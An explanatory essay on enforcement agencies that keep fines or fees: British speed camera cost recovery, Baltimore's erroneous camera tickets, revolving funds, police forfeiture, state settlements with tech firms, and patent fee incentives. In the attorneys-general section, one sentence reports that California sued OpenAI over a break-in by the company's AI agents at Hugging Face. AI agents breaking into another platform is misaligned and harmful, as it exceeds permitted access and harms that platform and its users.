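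By Becker's reasoning, fines should fall once detection is nearly certain, because a smaller fine then deters as many drivers. A government that wants revenue will also cut fines, because hardly anyone would speed past a camera if they were certain to be fined $1,000. But, as in the earlier driving example, the fine that raises the most money may be the wrong one for safety.

### Recovering costs in Britain

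British police began using speed cameras in 1992. Councils usually bought and installed them, the police changed the film and processed the penalties, and the fines went to the Treasury. *Safety Cameras in Great Britain* (2004) describes a 1996 evaluation that found large benefits from the cameras but little incentive to use them. The benefits went to people who avoided crashes, while police and councils got more work and no income. In spring 1996, Britain had only 102 cameras for about 700 sites, so most sites had no working camera at any given time.

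In April 2000 the Treasury let partnerships of police, highway authorities and courts in eight areas recover their camera costs from fines. A 2001 law allowed the scheme to spread, and by 2005 the scheme covered nearly all of Great Britain. Each partnership submitted a yearly plan for ministers to approve. The government refunded the partnership's audited costs from drivers' fines, which officials called "netting off", and the Treasury kept the rest.

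Suppose a camera costs £50,000 a year to run, and each driver it catches pays £60. It would catch 1,000 drivers a year on a dangerous road and 3,000 on a busier but safer one. The table shows what the local operator gains or loses under different rules.

| Who gets the fines | Dangerous road | Busier, safer road |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury keeps everything | Loses £50,000 | Loses £50,000 |
| Operator recovers its costs | Breaks even | Breaks even |
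| Operator keeps everything | Gains £10,000 | Gains £130,000 |

Letting camera operators recover their costs from fines pays for the cameras but gives the operators no reason to prefer the safer road. The central government gains more from the safer road, and it approved the partnerships' plans, but its surplus from the fines was small. In the year to March 2004, partnerships in England and Wales collected £113.6 million in fines and recovered £91.9 million in costs, according to *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010). The Treasury kept about £11.50 of each £60 penalty.

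The other £48.50 paid for equipment, staff and processing, so automated detection was not especially cheap on average. An additional penalty from an existing camera would have cost much less.

Allsop argues that partnerships never gained financially from imposing more penalties. They made no profit, but a partnership that wanted more staff and cameras could fund them through the scheme only if drivers kept paying fines. David Jamieson, a transport minister, partly acknowledged this in 2005. He told a parliamentary committee that vehicle inspectors would have no incentive to issue penalties because fines went straight to the general fund, but he made an exception for speed cameras (TheyWorkForYou, *Schedule 1*, 2005).

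### Where the cameras could go

The government also restricted where partnerships could put new cameras. At first, according to the European Commission, a fixed camera could go only where there had been at least four fatal or serious crashes per kilometre in the previous three years. By the end of the programme the minimum was three, but the site also had to reach a points total that included slight crashes. The Department for Transport's *Use of Speed and Red-Light Cameras for Traffic Enforcement* (2007) gives five points for each fatal or serious crash and one for each slight one. A one-kilometre site in a built-up area needed 22 points, so a site with three serious crashes also needed seven slight ones. A survey had to show that enough drivers were speeding, and the highway authority had to show that no cheaper and more suitable engineering solution existed.

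Partnerships could recover their costs only if they made the cameras conspicuous by painting fixed ones yellow and putting up warning signs. Hidden cameras would have caught more drivers, so these rules gave up some revenue to get people to slow down where crashes had happened.

But the siting rule didn't cover every camera. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, reports that about half the sites operating in March 2004 dated from before the local partnership joined the programme. The guidance at that time asked for a history of speed-related crashes but set no minimum number. Partnerships could also spend up to 15% of their camera time at exceptional sites, mainly places where residents were worried about speeding.

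### Fewer crashes, and how many would have stopped anyway

*A cost recovery system for speed and red-light cameras* (Gains, Humble and colleagues, 2003) found that deaths and serious injuries at camera sites fell 35% below the long-term trend in the pilot's first two years. The fall was 65% at fixed cameras and 29% at mobile ones. *London's Speed Camera Program Cut Ped Injuries in Half* (Power, 2003), whose title wrongly places the pilot in London, reports that 67% fewer vehicles were speeding where the cameras operated.

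Across all eight areas, deaths and serious injuries fell by only 4%, according to Hansard (2003). Ministers had reported an 18% fall after the first year, but they were comparing casualties with the average of the previous three years, not with the trend.

The four-year evaluation covered more than 4,000 sites in 38 areas. The number of vehicles breaking the speed limit fell by 70% at fixed sites and 18% at mobile ones. After allowing for the national trend, crashes that injured someone fell by 22%, and deaths and serious injuries fell by 42%. According to Hansard (2005), the 42% fall meant about 1,745 fewer people killed or seriously injured a year, including more than 100 fewer deaths.

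These figures exaggerate the effect of the cameras because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 1,000 identical stretches of road, each a kilometre long, average two serious crashes every three years. By chance, about 140 of them will have four or more in a particular three years, and those will average about 4.5. If officials put cameras on these 140 stretches, their average will fall to about two over the next three years even if the cameras do nothing. An evaluator who compared the two periods would credit the cameras with cutting crashes by more than half.

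Real roads are not equally dangerous, so a bad record partly reflects danger and partly bad luck. Six partnerships later supplied figures that help estimate the share due to luck. Their sites had 757 deaths, serious injuries or serious crashes (each partnership counted differently) in the three years before the period used to select them. Based on the national trend, that number should have fallen to about 681, but it was 910 in the selection period. Roughly a quarter of the 910 looks like bad luck. The siting rule kept cameras away from safe but profitable roads, but it also made the cameras' benefits harder to measure.

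Adjusting for this is difficult because nobody knows how many crashes a site would normally have had. Researchers attempted it for 216 urban sites by comparing them with similar roads elsewhere. The adjustment reduced the estimated fall in fatal and serious crashes from 51.6% to 17.6% at mobile sites, and from 38.9% to 23.5% at fixed sites. Allsop thinks it went too far, because engineers had picked roads with a particular speeding problem, not just a bad recent record. He judges that cameras prevented between 800 and 1,300 deaths and serious injuries in the year to March 2004, well below the official figure of 1,745. On that basis, the benefits were still about 2.3 times the costs.

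Luck is a less likely explanation for the speed measurements. At one busy site with a 30 mph limit, about 160 vehicles a day exceeded 35 mph while the camera was working, compared with about 1,800 when it was visibly out of action. The later study *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) adjusted for differences between roads with and without cameras and found a 15% fall in crashes at camera sites in England.

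*Are the safety benefits of fixed speed cameras real, or imaginary?* (Forster, 2014) describes research that found no evidence that fixed cameras had reduced crashes in the Thames Valley. The cameras' former operations manager called the research method badly flawed. The evidence as a whole still favours a real effect, though a smaller one than ministers announced.

### Why ministers ended the link

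In December 2005 the transport secretary, Alistair Darling, announced that netting off would end in 2007. He said that cameras already covered many of the worst sites where they were the right solution, and that some partnerships wanted few or no more cameras. He also wanted local authorities to choose from a wider range of safety measures. Fine money could pay only for cameras, enforcement and information. As Motorcycle News' *New DfT camera plan* paraphrases him, this made cameras "effectively free" to an authority, unlike other measures.

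Suppose a camera and a redesigned junction each cost £50,000, and the junction would prevent twice as many crashes. A council short of money would still have reason to choose the camera, because fines would pay for it. The siting rule was supposed to prevent this, but it let the highway authority judge whether an engineering solution would be better, and the same authority might have had to pay for that solution. Cost recovery avoided encouraging the pursuit of extra penalties, but it distorted the choice of safety measures.

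Politics may have mattered too, though Darling didn't mention it in his announcement. Andrew Mackay, an opposition MP, had called cameras an alternative form of taxation. The share of drivers who agreed that cameras were an easy way of making money out of motorists rose from 45% in 2003 to 52% in 2004–05.

From 2007 the government replaced the refunds with a road safety grant and planned to spend about £110 million a year on it in England, compared with the £93 million that camera partnerships there expected to spend in 2005–06. Parliament also gave ministers the power to share surplus camera fines with public bodies for road safety, but the *Road Safety Act 2006* (2006) still lists that section as not in force.

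It is hard to tell whether partnerships issued fewer penalties after they lost the refunds, because the government stopped publishing their accounts in a common format. Penalty income had already fallen to £104.6 million in the last year of refunds, even though there were three more partnerships than in 2004. Police may have been sending more drivers on speed awareness courses instead of fining them. The Treasury's surplus had shrunk to about £4 from each £60 penalty.

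Britain still had around 6,000 camera sites in 2010, so the end of netting off hadn't led to a mass removal. But the central grant for road safety ended that summer, and local partners had to pay for cameras out of their general budgets. This brought back the problem of the 1990s, when the people who paid for the cameras got none of the fines. Allsop estimated that switching off every camera would lead to about 800 more deaths and serious injuries a year.

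### Baltimore's wrong tickets

Maryland let its cities and counties profit from speed cameras. After covering the cost of its cameras, a locality could keep the remaining fine money, up to 10% of its total revenue, as long as it spent the money on public safety. Anything above that went to the state. A town with $2 million in total revenue could keep up to $200,000 after costs, a large sum for a small police department.

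The cap had no effect in Baltimore. The city issued 700,000 camera tickets in fiscal 2012 at $40 each, according to WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials*. Even if every driver had paid and the cameras had cost nothing, the city would have collected $28 million. That would have exceeded the cap only if the city's total revenue was below $280 million, and a city of more than 600,000 people collects far more than that.

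The contractor Xerox State and Local Solutions ran Baltimore's 83 speed cameras. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that at least seven of them were prone to ticketing drivers who were not speeding. According to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014), the city put the error rate at a quarter of 1%. Xerox then admitted that five cameras had an error rate of 5.2%. Those five had issued at least 15,000 tickets.

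The city had meanwhile hired a consultant, URS, to audit the system. *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) reports that URS found more than 10% of tickets were wrong and a further 26% were questionable. The city kept the audit secret until the newspaper obtained it. If the 10% rate held all year, about 70,000 tickets were wrong, compared with 1,750 at the rate the city had claimed. But the audit covered only 37 cameras on one day. The mayor's office called it inconclusive and pointed out that the city had already shut the cameras down, voided wrong tickets and paid refunds.

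Human review should have caught the obvious mistakes. Some tickets went to parked cars, and Xerox blamed "human error" for letting the mistakes through, according to Reason's *Manufacturer*. It takes little expertise to see that a parked car isn't speeding, so the reviewers probably approved many tickets without looking at them properly. Careful review costs money and reduces the number of tickets, so a city that keeps the fines has two reasons to neglect it.

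Baltimore and Xerox may not have wanted any false tickets, but at first they had little to lose from them. Most states presume that a camera ticket is accurate and leave the driver to prove otherwise. Many people would rather pay $40 than spend a morning in court, so a wrong ticket often brings in as much as a correct one. But once the errors became public, the city lost the whole programme.

In 2014, Maryland's legislature barred localities from paying camera contractors by the ticket and made contractors pay damages if more than 5% of the violations they submitted in a year were wrong. Localities also had to appoint an official to investigate disputed tickets. These changes removed the contractors' reason to produce more tickets, but Baltimore still kept the fines. A later report by the city's comptroller found an error rate of at least 2.9% over ten months, according to *Baltimore, Maryland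 Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*. That is a large number of mistakes, but the rate is below the 5% that triggers damages.

Errors also happen where the operator doesn't profit from fines. CIHT's *Speed cameras* reports that National Highways, which runs England's main roads, has found 2,650 wrongful camera activations since 2021, caused by a delay between the cameras and variable speed signs. And Maryland's cameras could improve safety even though localities kept the money. In Montgomery County, they cut the proportion of drivers going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit by 62% in the long term, according to Farmer (2024), in *Automated Traffic Law Enforcement*.

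### Cameras that lose money

Cameras raise little money if a city uses them mainly to warn people. Minneapolis recorded 33,829 violations in 2025 but sent warnings for 29,504 of them. It spent more than $955,900 on the pilot and collected just over $18,000, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis sees citations drop after speed cameras installed at 5 intersections*. Speeding by 10 miles an hour or more still fell by 51%. A city that runs cameras this way has no financial reason to issue extra tickets, but it has to find the money for the cameras every year.

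According to SFMTA's *Our Speed Cameras are Working*, San Francisco uses its camera revenue first to cover costs and then to pay for traffic calming and road improvements. The city can therefore use the revenue to pay for safer junctions as well as cameras, which British partnerships could not do under netting off. But more tickets also bring in more money for the city's road projects.

A programme that depends on fines loses income once drivers slow down. On a bypass in Leeds, cameras that measure average speed over a stretch of road replaced cameras that measured speed at a single point. Recorded offences fell from 4,077 to 911 in a year, according to the West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Safety cameras are putting the brakes on dangerous drivers* (2025). If fines had been paying for those cameras, more than three-quarters of the income could have been lost because the new cameras worked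 better.

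## American agencies that keep part of what they recover

While a speed camera produces thousands of small fines, a regulator or state attorney general brings far fewer cases, often against companies. A single settlement can exceed the office's annual budget. The lawyers earn salaries, but Lemos and Minzner argue that their agencies can still gain from large payments by spending the money or using the totals to impress legislators and the public.

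### Money the agency can spend

In 1996 Congress set up a revolving fund to fight health care fraud. Fines, civil penalties and forfeited property from fraud cases go into it, and federal agencies draw on it to investigate more fraud. Deposits ranged from $480 million in 1998 to $4.2 billion in 2012. Lemos and Minzner found no serious debate about the fund in the legislative record.

A 2004 law let the IRS hire private firms to collect old tax debts, pay them up to 25% of what they recovered and keep another 25% for its own collection work. Suppose IRS staff could collect $1 million of these debts at a cost of $100,000. If a private firm collects the money instead and takes $250,000, the public pays $150,000 more for the same result. But the IRS keeps $250,000 only if it uses the firm, so it has a reason to choose the more expensive method.

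State attorneys general, their states' chief lawyers, have many more arrangements of this kind. The table gives examples of the rules in force when Lemos and Minzner wrote.

| State | Type of case | What goes to the attorney general's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Antitrust | 10% of recoveries, or the amount spent if higher |
| Kansas | Antitrust | 20% |
| Nevada | Unfair trade practices | 50%, plus legal fees and costs |
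| California | False claims for public money | 33% |
| New Jersey | False claims for public money | 10% |
| Ohio | Any civil case | Up to 11% |

Legislators can respond to these funds by cutting an agency's ordinary budget, as they can with other earmarked money. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year, with $7 million from the legislature and $3 million from its cases. If the legislature cuts its share to $6 million, the agency has to recover $4 million from its cases to keep the same staff. It then depends more on winning, even though it has no more money to spend.

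The Department of Justice faced similar pressure in 1990, when it had budgeted for $470 million in forfeitures. With three months of the fiscal year left, the attorney general told federal prosecutors that "every effort must be made to increase forfeiture income". He warned that missing the target would expose the programme to criticism and undermine confidence in the department's budget projections.

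### Penalties that make an agency look good

An agency that sends every dollar to the Treasury may still want large penalties, because they are easier to measure than its success in preventing violations. Nobody can count the frauds that didn't happen, and a rise in detected violations could mean either that investigators have improved or that more people are breaking the law.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued 19 press releases about resolved cases in 2011 and 2012. All 19 included the amount the defendant had to pay, and 14 had it in the headline. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $22.5 million penalty against Google, which it described as its largest ever for violating a commission order.

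Agencies seem to advertise penalties most when they are under pressure. In April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers, and critics blamed the federal mine safety agency. The agency's budget request for 2013 cited its penalty total. The federal pipeline safety agency did the same after two fatal explosions and a large oil leak. The workplace safety agency, which is in the same department as the mine safety agency, had faced no recent disaster of that kind, and its request didn't mention penalties.

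Agencies often don't work hard to collect the penalties they impose, as they should if they cared only about deterrence. The SEC levied more than $480 million in penalties between 1997 and 2002 but had collected only 40% of it by 2003. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another financial regulator, had collected 45% of its penalties. Lemos and Minzner see this as a sign that agencies want publicity more than payment. An agency that can't keep the money loses nothing when a penalty goes unpaid, and few people notice.

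Lemos and Minzner predict that agencies with revolving funds will collect more. The health care fraud agencies did report collecting between 60% and just over 100% of what they were owed, though Lemos and Minzner are wary of these figures because it isn't clear how the agencies calculated them. The comparison with the SEC is also weak evidence of motive, because someone who stole from investors may have spent the money long before the SEC tries to collect it, while a hospital that overbilled the government usually still has money to pay.

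A salaried lawyer has a less obvious reason to care about the agency's budget. In a few cases, staff have benefited personally. A New Jersey prosecutor, for example, reportedly spent $6,000 of forfeited money on membership of a tennis and health club for his staff. But a larger budget doesn't reliably lead to promotions or pay rises. A lawyer who plans to move to a private firm may care more about a record of big wins, which helps attract clients.

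A career lawyer who wants an easier life might avoid big cases. This wouldn't necessarily reduce the total the agency recovers, because 50 easy settlements can bring in as much as one difficult trial. The law professor John Coffee compared the SEC's habit of bringing many cases and settling them for small sums to "issuing modest parking tickets for major frauds".

### How the cases change

Lemos and Minzner predict that agencies interested in money will bring more cases, because a case that was barely worth the effort becomes more attractive if the agency can spend part of the proceeds. Private plaintiffs respond this way. After Congress increased the damages available for employment discrimination in 1991, the number of lawsuits nearly tripled within several years. But Lemos and Minzner knew of no study testing whether revolving funds lead public agencies to bring more cases.

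They also expect agencies to prefer payments to orders. A company may gladly pay more to avoid an order that would change a profitable business, and the agency gets a better headline or a larger fund. Both sides are then happy with a settlement that does little to protect the public. Between 2004 and November 2009, the drug company Pfizer paid $2.75 billion in penalties for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, a little over 1% of its revenue from 2004 to 2008.

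Becker thought that fines could replace such orders, but they can do so only if they reflect the full harm. An agency that accepts a payment in place of an order has no obvious reason to insist that the payment reflect the full harm.

American developers who damaged a wetland commonly had to restore or protect one elsewhere. Environmental agencies began to accept payments instead, and the money did not always go to wetlands.

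A third predicted effect is competition between enforcers. Several agencies often have power over the same company, which has a limited amount of money to pay them. Competition could push a lazy agency to work harder, but it can also lower the price of a settlement. Suppose a company's customers have claims worth $100 million, and both an attorney general and a private lawyer want to represent them. If a settlement with either one ends the other's case, the company can offer $30 million to whoever accepts first. Lemos and Minzner think an attorney general is less likely than a private lawyer to take such an offer, because attorneys general have a duty to the public and less to gain.

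Finally, an agency may come to prefer punishing harm to preventing it. It can refuse a licence or shut down a dangerous operation before anyone gets hurt, but neither brings in money. Private plaintiffs are less prone to this because they would have to suffer the harm themselves to collect, whereas a regulator can collect for harm to other people. Of the four predictions, this one seems the most worrying where an accident could be very large, since no penalty afterwards could make up for it.

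### When an agency does too little

All of this assumes that the agency would otherwise enforce the law reasonably well. Lemos and Minzner think letting an agency keep some of the money it recovers can help when it is barely enforcing the law. Their example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous products such as faulty cribs. By 2007 it was short of money and commissioners, and it fined almost nobody.

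Congress responded in 2008 by raising the maximum penalty for a single violation from $5,000 to $100,000, and the maximum for a related series of violations from $1.25 million to $15 million. The commission's penalties rose from $3.7 million in 2008 to $9.8 million in 2009, then averaged $4.9 million a year over the next three years. Lemos and Minzner read these figures as a sign that the commission was not using its new powers, though companies might instead have started reporting hazards more promptly, which would leave less to punish.

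A revolving fund would give the commission money and a reason to use those powers. The fund would not necessarily reduce recalls. Companies usually want a dangerous product off the market, because each sale adds to their liability. Recalls are also easy to count, and the commission already reports them to Congress, so it would still get credit for them.

The same idea would work badly at the SEC, which in 2011 won orders for $2.8 billion and later asked for a budget of under $1.6 billion. Most revolving funds limit how much an agency can take. If the SEC's limit were well below what it already recovers, another successful case would add nothing to its budget. Lemos and Minzner suggest letting it keep 10% of everything it recovers, or everything above $1.5 billion. If defendants paid the 2011 orders in full, the first rule would give the SEC $280 million and the second $1.3 billion. The second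 would nearly double its budget and let it keep every further dollar it recovered, which is a much stronger incentive than a sluggish agency would need.

Lemos and Minzner describe financial incentives as "an engine, not a rudder", meaning an agency that keeps part of what it recovers will enforce more but may still choose easy cases over important ones. They present this as a theory and say the details will differ between agencies.

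### Police who keep what they seize

The best evidence on what happens when agencies keep what they recover comes from the forfeiture of property that police seize. Until 1984 the proceeds of federal forfeitures went to the Treasury. Congress thought federal agencies were not pursuing forfeiture hard enough, so it let the Department of Justice keep the money and share it with local police. Deposits in the department's fund grew from $27 million in 1985 to $1.8 billion in 2011. Congress had also widened the range of property that police could take, so the right to keep the money explains only part of that growth.

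Police may not end up with more money after a seizure, because the county that funds them can cut their budget. Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, compared seizures with county spending on police the following year. For each extra dollar that local police seized through the federal programme, counties cut police budgets by an estimated $1.55. The estimate fell to 95 cents, and became less certain, once they allowed for different trends in each state. Counties seemed to take back less of the money from seizures under state law, but those estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

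Counties took more from police when they were short of money. A county whose deficit was $100 per resident larger took back about 70 to 80 cents more of each dollar seized under the federal programme. Most of the diverted money went to courts and prisons.

Cause and effect could run the other way, with police seizing more because they expect a budget cut. Baicker and Jacobson checked this using mayoral elections, which tend to bring larger police budgets for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar in the police budget reduced seizures by only about six cents, so police trying to make up for expected cuts could explain little of the pattern. One remaining weakness is that the federal figures covered districts larger than counties, so the researchers had to split them among counties by population.

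If a county cut its police budget by the full amount the police seized, they would have no financial reason to seize anything, so the county does better to let them keep some of the money. Baicker and Jacobson (2007) describe the cuts that counties make as only partly undoing the incentive.

Police responded to how much of their seizures they could actually keep. State laws give police different shares, and a share ten percentage points higher was associated with 19 cents more in seizures per resident, compared with an average of $1.14. In states where counties took back little of what police gained, the same difference was associated with 28 cents more in seizures per resident and about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, or 4% of the average. In other states, drug arrests hardly changed.

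Where police actually kept the money, they also made a smaller share of their drug arrests for selling rather than possession. Police can spend the cash a buyer carries but not the drugs a seller carries. In the 1980s, New York police set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where buyers were arriving with money, rather than the northbound side, where sellers were leaving with drugs.

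The states' sharing rules did not change during the period, so these results come from comparing states. States that let police keep more may also take a harder line on drugs for other reasons. The 2007 article also reports that heroin prices rose, which suggests that the extra policing made the drug more expensive to supply. Congress wanted this, so the change in police behaviour was not simply a distortion.

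Other studies differ on how much forfeiture money matters. *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing* (Kelly and Kole, 2016) found some signs that police changed their behaviour, but the effects were very small. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2021) estimated that the 1984 law reduced crime by about 17%. The paper compared places where the law let police keep more than state law had allowed with places where it made less difference.

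That is a strong result in favour of letting enforcers keep money. It seems to conflict with Kelly's *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue?* (2019), which used more than a decade of data on federal payments to local police and found no meaningful effect on crime. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, published the study. The two findings could both be correct. A new right to keep seized property might have changed how police worked in the 1980s, while extra payments decades later might have made little difference to departments already used to the money.

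Kelly also found that a 1% rise in local unemployment went with a nine-percentage-point rise in seizures, according to Reason's *Asset Forfeiture Funding Has Little Impact on Solving Crimes, Says New Study*. This is only suggestive, because unemployment might increase crime as well as agencies' need for money.

*To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) offers better evidence of a revenue motive because it compares the effect of local deficits under different forfeiture rules. Where officials could more easily keep the proceeds, deficits led to more seizures and more arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution. Arrests of white people for prostitution rose by a similar amount, but their arrests for drugs and drunk driving did not change with deficits.

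Police also seem to choose the law that lets them keep the most money. Worrall and Kovandzic, in a 2008 study quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that police collected significantly less through the federal programme in states with generous forfeiture laws. If a state reduces what its police can keep, they may therefore use federal law instead.

This may not fully apply to regulators. Police can seize cash at the roadside from someone who can't afford to fight for it, while a large company has lawyers and can force the government to prove its case. The budget findings probably apply better. A legislature can take back money that a regulator keeps, just as a county does with its police, so an agency allowed to keep 20% of what it recovers may gain less than that.

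### State attorneys general and technology companies

Some of the largest state recoveries have come from technology companies. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims that Facebook had used facial recognition on people's photos without their consent. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over its handling of location, private browsing and biometric data. Both settlements pay the state rather than the people whose data was at issue. Texas law generally sends penalties that the attorney general wins to the state treasury.

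Ken Paxton, the attorney general, announced the Meta settlement as the largest that a single state had ever won. Lemos and Minzner had this kind of publicity in mind. It is especially useful to an elected official, and voters choose the attorney general in 43 states.

Texas hired private law firms for both cases, using Keller Postman and McKool Smith against Meta and Norton Rose Fulbright against Google. State law allows such firms to work for a contingency fee, which they receive only if the state recovers money. This gives the lawyers enforcing the law a personal stake in the recovery, which public enforcement had removed by paying salaries. It also lets a state sue a rich company without first finding the money for a long case.

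Texas limits the lawyers' fee in two ways. It generally can't exceed 35% of the recovery, or four times the lawyers' normal hourly charges. If a firm spends 20,000 hours on a case at $500 an hour, its normal charges are $10 million, so it can receive at most $40 million, which is less than 3% of a $1.4 billion settlement. Recovering more than about $114 million wouldn't increase the firm's fee. The lawyers still have a strong reason to win some money, but little personal reason to prefer an order that changes the company's behaviour.

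States have since sued AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued in November over a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state blames inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

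Who would receive the penalties depends on the state and the law it uses. Under the California rule that Lemos and Minzner describe, money that the attorney general wins in consumer protection cases must pay for more consumer protection enforcement, so the state's enforcers would benefit directly from penalties won under that law. Florida's revolving fund holds money from antitrust, racketeering and false-claims cases, and would not obviously cover a case about misleading safety claims. The legislature decides how to spend that fund, and any balance above three times the relevant sections' combined budgets goes to general revenue.

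California faces a clear conflict between seeking a payment and seeking an order. The state says OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, so the most useful outcome might be an order requiring the company to improve them and let outsiders check the work. A large payment would be easier to announce and would fund more cases. The attorney general could demand both, but a company will usually pay more if the state requires fewer changes.

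### When the judge has a stake

The Constitution limits these arrangements mainly by restricting who can judge a case. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the mayor of a village near Cincinnati had tried Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position. It did not require proof that the mayor had been biased.

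The Court extended this rule to a government's income in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972). The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, earned nothing extra from convictions, but he was responsible for the village's finances as well as its traffic court. Fines, fees and costs from the court supplied more than a third of village revenue every year and about half in one. The Court held that this could also tempt him to convict. A driver's right to a new trial before another judge did not solve the problem, because the first judge had to be neutral too.

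*Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) shows how much freedom enforcers have when they don't also judge the case. The Department of Labor had accused a restaurant company, Jerrico, of breaking child labour rules and proposed penalties of about $103,000. The law let the office that enforced these rules use the penalties to cover its costs, which Jerrico argued made the office biased. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the office acted more like a prosecutor than a judge. Jerrico could take the dispute to an administrative law judge, who had no stake in the money and cut the total to $18,500.

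The office's financial stake was also small. Penalties came to less than 1% of its budget, no official's salary depended on them, and the office had been returning more unspent money to the Treasury than it collected in penalties. The Court said that prosecutors must meet some standard of fairness but did not decide how large a financial interest would violate it. A state attorney general's office that gets much of its budget from settlements has a far larger interest than the office in *Marshall* had.

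In 2018 a federal judge in New Mexico ruled that Albuquerque's programme for seizing cars gave officials an unconstitutional incentive, because the programme could spend what it raised with little outside control. Such rulings are uncommon, and *Marshall* allows most revolving funds as long as somebody neutral decides the case. But most companies settle with regulators, so no judge decides whether they owed the money.

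## The US Patent Office and fees that reward approval

Keeping fines can lead an agency to punish people too readily, and depending on fees can lead it to approve applications too readily if it earns more by approving them than by refusing them. The best-studied example is the US Patent and Trademark Office, which decides whether an invention is new and enough of an advance to deserve a patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention, usually until 20 years after the application. If the office grants a patent for something already known or obvious, customers pay more and rivals avoid an idea that should have been free to use.

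### What the office earns from a grant

Fees covered only about half of the Patent Office's costs until 1991, when Congress made the office depend on them almost entirely. Applicants pay for filing, search and examination at the start, whatever the office decides. They pay an issue fee only if they get the patent, and renewal fees only if they want to keep it in force. The table compares a large company's fees in 2011, from *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013), with those in 2026, from the USPTO's *Current fee schedule*.

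| Fee | When the company pays | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | With the application | $1,090 | $2,000 |
| Issue | On grant | $1,510 | $1,290 |
| First renewal | 3.5 years after grant | $980 | $2,150 |
| Second renewal | 7.5 years after grant | $2,480 | $4,040 |
| Third renewal | 11.5 years after grant | $4,110 | $8,280 |

A rejected application now brings in $2,000, while a granted one can bring in $17,760. The average granted application brings in less than that because many owners let their patents lapse. In the years that Frakes and Wasserman studied, owners renewed about 85% of patents at the first renewal date, 63% at the second and 44% at the third. At those rates, granting one more patent to a large company would bring in $1,290 at once and about $8,000 over the next 12 years. Issuing and maintaining a patent costs the office very little, so it can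 spend nearly all of this money on other work.

The office also needs the fees from granted patents. In 2011 it spent about $3,600 examining an average application, which was about $2,500 more than it collected from a large company before deciding whether to grant the patent. Each patent it granted to a large company then brought in about $5,700, at the same renewal rates. The office therefore had to grant about 44% of large companies' applications to cover the cost of examining all of them. Individuals, small businesses and nonprofits paid half price, so the office would have lost money on their applications even if it had granted every one.

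Small applicants filed about 29% of applications, so the office needed to grant roughly 54% overall to break even on examination. It granted about 70% of the applications it closed between 1983 and 2010, but the 54% estimate leaves out the office's other costs and assumes a steady number of applications. When applications increase, the extra renewal fees arrive years after the office has to start paying more examiners.

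### Who gained after 1991

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether depending on fees had made the office more willing to grant patents. They compared groups of applications that brought in different amounts of money, because a change in the overall grant rate after 1991 might have reflected a change in the quality of applications. Owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94% of semiconductor patents, compared with 62% of patents on amusement devices, and large companies paid twice as much as small applicants. If money affected decisions, the grant rate for the more profitable groups should have risen relative to the rate for other groups.

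The Patent Office's records, which Frakes and Wasserman obtained through freedom of information requests, show that pattern. If one field's renewal rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points relative to the other's after 1991. Large applicants' grant rate rose by 6.4 points relative to small applicants'. A constant advantage for large companies, such as having better lawyers, wouldn't explain that change.

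The groups were not moving apart in this way before 1991, but the gap took several years to appear afterwards, which leaves more room for other causes. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office was under little pressure at first because it had just begun to collect the third renewal fee. They also checked whether longer patent terms, the growth of software patents or a change in who applied could explain the result, and found that it held up.

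Frakes and Wasserman's evidence about the office's motives is weaker. The bias was stronger when, by their measure, the office was short of money, and weaker between 1991 and 2003, when Congress held back some of the fees and typically spent them on other programmes. In 2002, for example, the office collected $304 million in fees that it could not spend. They conclude that managers wanted to pay for the office's work, not to enlarge its budget for their own benefit.

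But the office's finances were worsening around the time Congress stopped diverting the fees, so the two effects are hard to separate. When Frakes and Wasserman included both in the same analysis, a shortage of money no longer had a clear effect on the comparison between fields, though it still had one on the comparison between large and small applicants. An office that wanted a bigger budget would also have granted more patents once it could spend the fees.

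The study measures how some applicants gained relative to others, so it can't show how many patents the office should have refused. It does suggest that the discount for small applicants partly backfired. Congress intended the discount to help them, but it also reduced what the office earned from their patents.

### Whether the problem has gone away

A 2011 law let the office set its own fees, as long as the total only covers its costs. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024), in *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options*, argue that this removed the reason for the bias. If the office expects a shortfall, it can now raise its fees, which is more reliable than granting extra patents and waiting years for the renewal fees. It also has a reserve to cover a bad year. The Patent Office paid for their study, though they wrote it independently.

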